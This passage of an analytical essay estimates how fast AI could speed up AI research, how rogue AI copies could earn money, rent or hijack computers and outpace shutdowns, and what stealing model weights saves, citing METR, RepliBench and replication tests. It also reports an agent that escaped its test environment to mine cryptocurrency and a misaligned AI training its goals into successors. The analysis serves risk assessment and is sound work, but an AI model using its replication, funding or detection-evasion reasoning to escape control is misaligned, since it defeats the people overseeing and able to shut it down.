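Developers use much more computing power on this kind of exploration than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and falls to 12.2% without it. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs probably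 account for a larger share of computation than of spending, since experiments leave chips idle more often.

More copies don't add any of this experimental capacity, and they may reduce it, because a chip that is running a copy isn't running an experiment. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function. In the simplest one, called Cobb-Douglas, labor (L) and experiment compute (C) might count equally:

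**progress = L^0.5 × C^0.5**

With the same chips, 100 times the labor again gives 10 times the progress, even if the copies never duplicate work. A more general formula lets the two inputs replace each other more or less easily:

**progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table shows the effect of adding labor while experiment compute stays fixed.

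| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the progress | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

If the elasticity is 0.5, a hundred million copies could barely double the pace of research, but if it is 2, they could increase it far more. It's unclear from the data which value is closer to the truth. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, labor and compute could easily substitute for each other, but when they accounted for the growing size of the AI models that researchers need to experiment on, the two could hardly substitute for each other at all.

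Historical data may also mislead, since no laboratory has ever had far more workers than it could supply with experiments. Researchers in that position would work differently. They could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs earlier and check their code more carefully before using any chips. They would also benefit from better "research taste", the skill of choosing informative experiments. However, some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, so researchers would still need to run some large experiments.

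Dean expected experiments to matter more than copies. In his best guess for 2027, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and about 6% to run AI researchers. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a developer makes the most progress by dividing its chips between experiments and labor in proportion to their exponents. A split of 35 to 6 would be best if the exponent on labor were only about 0.15, and running 100 times as many copies would then only double the pace of research.

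### When does the loop speed itself up?

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so further progress takes more and more work. Let A be the number of workers of a given ability that the developer's chips can run. Better algorithms raise A. Suppose that its growth rate depends on the number of workers at the power a, which allows for both duplicated work and scarce experiments, and that h measures how fast new ideas get harder to find:

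**growth rate of A = constant × workers^a / A^h**

With a fixed set of chips, the number of workers is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(a − h). Each doubling takes less time than the one before if a is larger than h, and more time if h is larger.

With a threefold yearly improvement, A doubles in 7.6 months. Five doublings at that pace would take 38 months and give 32 times as many workers. If the first doubling still takes 7.6 months but a is 0.5 and h is 0.3, all five take 29 months. If h is 0.7 instead, they take 51 months. Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on small differences in the values of a and h, which nobody knows well.

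The formula underestimates progress in one way, because it counts additional workers and not improvements in their ability. But algorithms can't keep getting more efficient forever on the same chips, so even an accelerating loop must eventually slow down.

### Speed-ups inside the laboratories

Published figures for how much AI speeds up research measure very different things. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that it still implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled, as long as the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

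People's own estimates are lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR gave tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of such claims. Under this test, a fourfold speed-up means the company would be equally happy to lose its AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. In April 2026, the essay considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level.

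METR assessed how quickly all this work is improving Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

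That estimate depends on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2 on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can read that METR saw no strong diminishing returns but not why. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents and had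 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold, but it is hard to tell when the company has crossed it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up below that threshold, but a private version expressed less certainty. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

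### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates how much:

- Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
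- Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiments. If both count equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, labor must speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that it must be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because self-reports are often too high and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially more or less than ten.

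More chips for experiments could also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's finding that faster growth in training compute wasn't a large factor, but thinks that growth in experiment compute probably was. In Cotra's formula, if algorithms improved three times as fast and experiment compute was twice what the old trend would have provided, the researchers would need to be only 4.5 times as fast, not 9. METR saw internal data that Tadepalli hasn't seen, and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. But Anthropic kept private the data that could settle the question.

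### How soon could superhuman AI follow?

In 2023, Tom Davidson published one of the first detailed models of this feedback loop, in which AI gradually takes over the tasks involved in improving chips and algorithms. His central estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster scenario. In it, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4 in early 2027, 10 by the middle of the year, 50 in the fall and 2,000 once AI is superintelligent. At a factor of 50, a week of research produces as much algorithmic progress as people alone would make in almost a year.

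These multipliers already allow for large diminishing returns. In early 2027, Dean's hundreds of thousands of copies, each thinking about 20 times as fast as a person, speed up research by a factor of only 4. During the rest of the year, their combined output grows about fourfold while the multiplier grows 500-fold, so nearly all of the later acceleration must come from better researchers rather than more of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since stressed that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely, and that their median estimates were later.

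Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have been delayed until sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. Their preliminary analysis in July raised the figure to 75%.

METR's assessment changed the forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

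They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They compared several ways of estimating when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

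| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods aren't independent, since most start from recent data about one company. The researchers' full model had also just failed badly, and they weren't sure why. The simpler extrapolations are easier to understand, but each assumes that a trend of a year or so will continue.

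Extrapolating AI progress is especially uncertain for research taste. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks, and their length is measured by how long they take skilled people. Models have done less well on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems with known answers, but they may have to wait months to learn whether a research direction was a good one.

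Tadepalli raises a different objection, that METR's evidence is about AI that does AI research and doesn't show that such AI would soon surpass experts in everything else. Skills in other fields may require data that a laboratory can't produce on its own chips, such as the results of medical trials or years of experience running a business. A superhuman AI researcher might spend a long time gathering that data before it could build anything superhuman in those fields.

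Ege Erdil, whose analysis of inference costs appeared earlier, also expects a slower transition. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, summarized in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that the world needs a realistic plan in either case. Even at Erdil's 20%, the people who check whether these systems are safe may have only about two years to prepare.

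A slower transition would leave more time for such checks, but the time would help only if people used it before handing the research over to AI. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. A misaligned AI could train its own goals into the next model while people relied on it to check that model for faults, even if it wasn't good at war or politics.

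## Could a model outside its developer's control find enough computers to matter?

Keeping the number of copies low might not keep people safe. In the appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines a world that runs human-level AI on only a tiny share of its computers. He uses the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone who can rent enough computing power can turn it into a large AI workforce. A single copy might break into a few servers, recruit human allies and start making money, which the allies would use to rent servers for more copies. To outsiders, they might look like a small investment firm. Karnofsky adds that the copy might not even need allies to rent servers, because cloud companies don't usually require customers to show up in person.

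This threat is called autonomous replication, or rogue replication when nobody responsible for the model still controls it. Drawing on METR's work from 2024, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides it into the abilities to make money, acquire computers, install and maintain copies on them, and adapt to obstacles. The model doesn't have to escape by itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that somebody might launch such a system on purpose, for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and then lose interest while it keeps running.

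### What a copy has to earn

According to Qu and colleagues, for a system to support itself financially, its expected income must at least cover the cost of inference, outside tools, cloud services, transaction fees and failed attempts. For a large model, chip rental is likely to be the largest of these costs.

The hypothetical trillion-parameter model needs at least 16 H100s. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Renting without a long commitment costs more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* cites a market median of about $3.39 an hour, and Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* lists its own price at $3.49. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

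At $3.39 per chip an hour, the 16 chips cost $54 an hour, or about $475,000 a year. At Amazon's price, they cost $96 an hour. The eight-chip version, with weights rounded to 4 bits, would cost half as much.

A lone copy would have to earn $54 every hour. But the same machine has room for about 46 copies with 100,000 tokens of context each, so if all of them have work, each needs to earn only $1.18 an hour. Qu and colleagues cite a similar figure, about one dollar an hour, for running MiniMax M2.5, a real model, in some set-ups.

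For $54, the machine can generate about 6.6 million tokens in an hour. It has to read 46 long contexts as well as the weights, which limits each copy to about 40 tokens a second. The second column of the table assumes that the copies use as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks, which was 100,000 to 1 million for each hour of human work. The third column assumes that each task needs 100 times more inference.

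| | Same tokens per task as GPT-5 | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work done per hour of rent | 7 to 66 | 0.07 to 0.66 |
| Rent for one hour of human work | $0.82 to $8.20 | $82 to $820 |

If customers paid $120 an hour, the rate for a human engineer in METR's comparison, the copies in the second column would make a very large profit. Those in the third would earn between $8 and $80 for every $54 of rent, so they would lose money over most of that range. Extra thinking hurts a self-funding copy more than it hurts a developer, because a developer can run an unprofitable model for years on investors' money, while a copy that can't cover its rent loses its machine. This obstacle to self-funding copies would be temporary, since prices have been falling fast enough that two to three years of decline would cancel a hundredfold increase in cost.

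All this assumes that the copies can find and satisfy customers, and the evidence on that is much less favorable. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, on which even leading agents had low success rates, such as 2.5%. A copy paid for one project in 40 would have to cover the rent for 40 attempts with each payment, raising the rent per paid hour of work from $0.82–$8.20 to $33–$330. Another agent, which generated and published more than 2,000 blog posts, earned about $200 in a week, enough to rent the 16 chips for less than four hours.

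Both results are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. At a success rate of 25%, rent would be only $3 to $33 per paid hour. Even so, income looks like a more serious obstacle than computing costs. Qu and colleagues note that no good benchmark yet measures both what agents earn and what they spend on the same work.

### How fast could the population grow?

Suppose the copies rent machines for a month, get paid at the end of it, and spend everything they earn on rent for the next month. If their earnings exceed the rent by a margin m, the number of machines grows by a factor of 1 + m each month. If owners or authorities shut down a share s of the machines before the copies are paid, the factor becomes:

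**monthly growth factor = (1 + m) × (1 − s)**

The population shrinks once s is larger than m / (1 + m). In the table, the two columns with times assume no shutdowns.

| Earnings above rent | Time to double | Time to go from 16 chips to 10,000 | Monthly losses that stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 months | 5.6 years | 9% |
| 50% | 1.7 months | 16 months | 33% |
| 100% | 1 month | 9 months | 50% |

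If the copies got paid every week, the same margins would produce the same growth in about a quarter of the time. Shutdowns would slow growth: at a margin of 50%, losing 20% of the copies each month raises the population's doubling time from 1.7 months to 3.8. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race, in which the population survives if it brings new copies online faster than people take them down.

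Ten thousand H100s would cost about $300 million a year to rent. They could support 150,000 human-equivalent workers, less than 1% of what OpenAI's hardware could run at the end of 2025. Karnofsky's 300 million workers would need 20 million chips, which would cost about $600 billion a year, and a buyer on that scale would drive up prices long before it got them all. An AI population that rents chips at market prices could do a lot of damage, but it would have to become a major part of the world economy before it could overpower humanity by numbers.

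### Computers the copies don't pay for

Copies that break into other people's computers have no rent to pay. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat such copies as a biological population, which grows when additions outnumber losses. Each agent tries to add new agents and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the population disappears in the same period. The growth rate per period is then:

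**κ × q − μ**

If each success adds 0.5 agents on average and 10% of agents disappear per round of attempts, the population grows only if more than 20% of attempts succeed. This threshold is the same for a population of any size, because additions and losses both scale with the number of agents. If each agent succeeds 10% of the time, a thousand agents decline at the same average percentage rate as one.

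Size does matter if the agents work together, because a larger group can search through more approaches. Crawley and Tanaka replace q with a joint chance of success that rises with the number of agents. For example, suppose a single agent fails 90% of the time, and each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by about 3.4%. With the same additions and losses as before, a group of ten slowly dies out, while a group of eleven grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, which also occurs in animals that depend on cooperation to survive.

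These numbers are invented, and Crawley and Tanaka don't offer the model as a forecast. The model implies that a test showing five agents can't spread doesn't show that 5,000 couldn't. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how their collective hacking ability changes as the group grows.

The result depends on the generous assumption that a successful joint attempt adds new agents in proportion to the size of the group. This is reasonable if the group discovers a flaw that every member can use on a different target. But if the group breaks into a single data center with room for 100 copies, it gains at most 100 agents, however many took part. With losses of 10% per period, a group that gained at most 100 agents each period could never grow beyond about 1,000. Crawley and Tanaka also leave out scarcity and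 assume that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, though they acknowledge that both could change with size.

### What tests have found

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for four skills that replication requires: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9 groups.

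Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because a model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. But a real population of copies could also try many times, as long as its failures didn't expose it.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these groups of tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. The Institute judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete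 all four only 13% of the time.

Later tests of longer sequences show the same trend. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a 2026 study in which the success rate on a complete replication task rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Experts who spoke to Live Science still thought it was too soon to panic.

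Models can also manage longer tasks than before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimates that autonomous replication would require tasks lasting weeks, and gives GPT-5's limit as 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the limit would reach a 40-hour working week in about 15 months, around the end of 2026, so GPT-5's limit is no longer much reassurance.

The Institute found no evidence in 2025 that models try to replicate without being told to. Live Science mentions one case that comes close. In a December 2025 study, scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agent obtained computing power and used it to make money, but the article doesn't describe it as copying itself.

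### Small models on household devices

A much smaller model needs much less hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

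Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. In a separate experiment, the researchers got a model with 26 billion parameters to run, though slowly, on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers used their software to start the models and told the models to spread, and the target machines required no password. The missing password is the most serious weakness, because getting into a protected machine is one of the hardest parts of spreading. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Zhou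 and Freeman describe the tests as simplified, but the tests do show that a model can handle much of what comes after a break-in.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double within days. If it doubled every three days, 1,000 infected boxes would become a million in a month. At 15 boxes per copy, a million boxes would run about 67,000 slow copies of a model far weaker than the best ones. Those copies could be a very persistent nuisance and perhaps a useful tool for crime, but they wouldn't be a workforce of human-level AI. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights of the trillion-parameter model would fill the entire memory of 125 boxes, which would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections for every token.

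### What stands in the way

Devices that nobody watches are too small to run a strong model, and hardware that can run one nearly always has an owner who can turn it off. The models most capable of earning money also need the largest and most conspicuous machines. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 63 H100s, and renting eight servers with 64 chips in total would cost $217 an hour.

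Even customers with money can have trouble getting such machines. SemiAnalysis found that short-term rentals of every type of chip were sold out in early 2026. A population that could rent only on one-year contracts would have to commit to paying about $330,000 for each 16-chip machine, even at the lower contract price, and would grow much more slowly than in the monthly model. By fall, companies were again advertising chips by the hour, so this barrier varies with the market.

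Identity checks are another obstacle. In RepliBench, every model failed a simulated check of the kind banks use to verify customers. The Institute expected scores to improve substantially as image generators got better, so a check based on pictures alone won't stop models for long. Some cloud and AI services also accept cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank account. A human accomplice can pass the check using their own identity, so identity checks are better at stopping a copy that acts alone than one with an owner or allies.

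A cloud provider can shut down a machine in moments once it knows what is running there, but finding out is difficult. If the copies do ordinary paid work and pay their bills, the provider has little reason to look, and 10,000 chips would be less than 0.1% of the world's total. Copies that commit fraud or attack other computers are more likely to attract complaints from victims and attention from the police. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that shutdowns might also select for copies that hide well, although copies with identical weights would differ only in their instructions, tools and notes unless they could retrain themselves.

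Competition may be the most important limit in a world where AI is already widespread. Lawful companies can run equally good models on the same chips, and they don't have to hide, replace confiscated machines or find customers willing to deal with an anonymous seller. As they compete, the price of an hour's work should fall toward the cost of the computing. A rogue population that loses a third of its machines each month needs a margin of 50% to stay the same size, so lawful competitors could undercut it. It could avoid this competition by turning to crime, since lawful companies don't compete for the proceeds of fraud.

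This protection is much weaker in Karnofsky's "dry tinder" world, where people keep human-level AI scarce. An hour of the AI's work would still sell for about what a person charges, so an escaped copy could outbid ordinary customers for chips. This is why Karnofsky considers that world in many ways more dangerous than one full of AI. A government that restricted human-level AI would also have to watch who rents large numbers of chips and what they run on them.

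## What does a thief of the weights gain, and what must the thief still pay?

Someone who steals a model's weights skips the training run, the failed experiments before it, and the time both took. The thief still has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and doesn't get the developer's later improvements. Theft saves almost the whole cost of having such a model for someone who wants to run a few hundred copies, but only a small share of it for someone who wants to run a million.

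### What the theft saves

At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model cost about $17 million. Grok 4's training run used about 40 times as much computation, which would cost about $680 million at the same price and efficiency. The real figure may be higher because chips work less efficiently in reinforcement learning, and Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Leading models from a few years ago cost less to train. In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, the research institute RAND cited costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

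Research costs far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing bill in 2024. At that ratio, developing the invented model would take about $150 million of computing on top of its $17 million final run, not counting salaries.

The thief gets the result of this research but not the methods. A later RAND report points out that know-how is much harder to contain than weights, because developers can keep weights in one guarded place, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Know-how may also be worth more to a serious competitor. Denain and Wu argue that a company that learns what works could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. If it could skip all the exploration, it would pay about a tenth, and it could do the same for the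 next model. A thief who has only the weights avoids the cost of developing this model but would still have to pay the full cost of developing its successor.

### What the thief still pays

RAND's 2024 study lists only two other things a thief needs: computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

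Computing power is the larger expense. At ten copies per chip, the invented model's 16 H100s can run about 160 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Renting the chips costs about $330,000 a year on a one-year contract, or $475,000 without one, so each copy costs $2,000 to $3,000 a year. On long tasks, only 46 copies would fit on the chips.

At the same rate per chip, OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could have run about 17 million copies, more than 100,000 times as many as the thief's machine. To run even the 35,000 copies that the invented model's training cluster could run, the thief would have to rent 3,500 chips for about $72 million a year, four times the cost of the final training run.

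The next table compares one year of running costs with the costs that theft avoids. It assumes that chips rent for the same price whether they train the model or run it, and that the final training run uses a tenth of all research computing.

| Chips the thief runs for a year | Copies | Rent at $2.35 an hour | Saving, as a share of final run plus rent | Saving, as a share of all research plus rent |
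|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160 | $330,000 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 3,500 | 35,000 | $72 million | 22% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 1 million | $2.1 billion | 1% | 9% |

### If most of the cost is thinking

Ord argues that inference scaling makes stolen weights less valuable. If each task takes 100 times more inference, a thief needs 350,000 chips to do the work that 3,500 did before, at about $7 billion a year. A saving of $17 million hardly matters compared with that bill, and even the full $170 million of research computing is only about 2% of it.

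In October 2025, Ord added an exception to the February version of the argument. Some thieves need very good answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and can afford a lot of inference for each one. On the rented machine described earlier, an hour's worth of human work costs $82 to $820 at 100 times the usual inference. A company that needs a million hours of work would pay at least $82 million, while a group that needs 100 hours would pay $8,200 to $82,000. Inference scaling also allows more models to reach the necessary level, so the thief has more targets.

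Kidd argued in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that a model that gets its ability from long thinking can have fewer parameters than an equally capable model that doesn't, so its file is smaller and easier to smuggle out of a data center. But it is also more expensive to use. Kidd expected terrorists to have trouble paying for much output, and concluded that fewer groups could use a stolen model at full strength. On balance, this made Kidd less worried about reckless action by a single group.

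Ord's exception weakens that conclusion. Kidd is probably right that a terrorist group couldn't afford a large AI workforce, but the group may not need one. Longer thinking can't fully make up for a weak model, and that limit protects people in this case.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

A thief saves the cost of training an equally good model, and that cost keeps falling. According to Ord's first version, published by Forethought, it falls about fourfold a year because algorithms and chips both improve. At that rate the saving halves every six months. A model that cost $680 million to train would cost $170 million to match after one year, $43 million after two and $11 million after three. The saving disappears if somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model in the meantime.

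The thief's copy also falls behind the best models. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model stolen a year ago can complete tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model can. The thief also doesn't benefit from most of the fall in inference prices, since much of it comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation.

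Stolen weights lose value over time, but this does little to reduce the risk if the model has a dangerous ability. Helping somebody make a weapon is just as harmful two years later, and the stolen file is worth less only because more people can get the same help elsewhere.

### Three thieves

**A state with large data centers** mostly gains time. With 100,000 spare H100-equivalents, it could run about a million copies of the model. This would take around 110 megawatts, based on the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's data centers. Theft would save such a state less than a tenth of its first-year costs (see the table), but developing the model itself might have taken years or failed.

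The most valuable target would be a model that can do AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, predicts that models will earn their developers more through internal research than through sales to customers. A state that stole such a model could use it to design a successor, so it would matter less that the stolen weights were going out of date. The draft assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Because $1 billion is a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, even a very expensive theft could be a bargain. The state would still be short of chips, though. Kidd notes that if two countries have the same model, the one with more chips and electricity can do more with it, and 100,000 H100-equivalents are only about 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

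**A criminal group** could pay for 16 chips out of its profits, but it could also buy access to a leading model or download a weaker one for free. The advantage of theft is privacy. A developer can watch what its customers do, refuse their requests and close their accounts, but not once the model runs on someone else's machines. Stealing the weights takes skill but copying them doesn't, so if the group sold or published the file, one theft could supply thousands of people who could not have broken in themselves.

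The cost gap matters most for **a small violent group**. Renting 16 H100s for a month costs about $39,000 at the short-term price, and a month is more than enough time for a few hundred difficult questions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, according to experts Anthropic consulted, AI could contribute to a chemical or biological attack mainly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. Privacy would therefore be very useful to such a group, and anyone who has the weights can ask in private as often as they like. The group probably couldn't steal a leading model's weights by itself and is more likely to get them from a criminal or a public leak.

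### How well do developers guard the weights?

RAND's 2024 study is the usual reference on this question. RAND interviewed 32 experts, described 38 kinds of attack (from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins), and defined five security levels.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
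| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

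*Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that the level each company has reached isn't public and that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for the model Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but it doesn't cover states that target the company specifically. Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls, including a rule that employees must get a second person's approval each time they need access to the weights.

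The standard became narrower in the same month. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until a change to a footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic uses "sophisticated insiders" to mean anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These people are best placed to steal the weights, and RAND's experts had generally agreed that insiders were a major risk.

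The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security close to RAND's SL4 for any developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, or have doubled the pace of AI progress. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the second threshold. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone. Its own plan for that threshold includes research into much stronger security and complete records of its AI development work.

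*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, summarizes Anthropic's argument that some commitments only make sense if competitors match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. This argument is weaker for theft than for some other risks. A state that steals Anthropic's best model gets it however careless Anthropic's competitors are, although it might have stolen a similar one from them.

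### File size as a defense

Weights are much larger than most stolen secrets, so developers can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of such limits in 2025 and hopes eventually to set them so low that its staff would very probably notice a theft before the whole file was gone. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if attackers have taken over the software undetected. They expect the same defenses to help against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself to outside computers.

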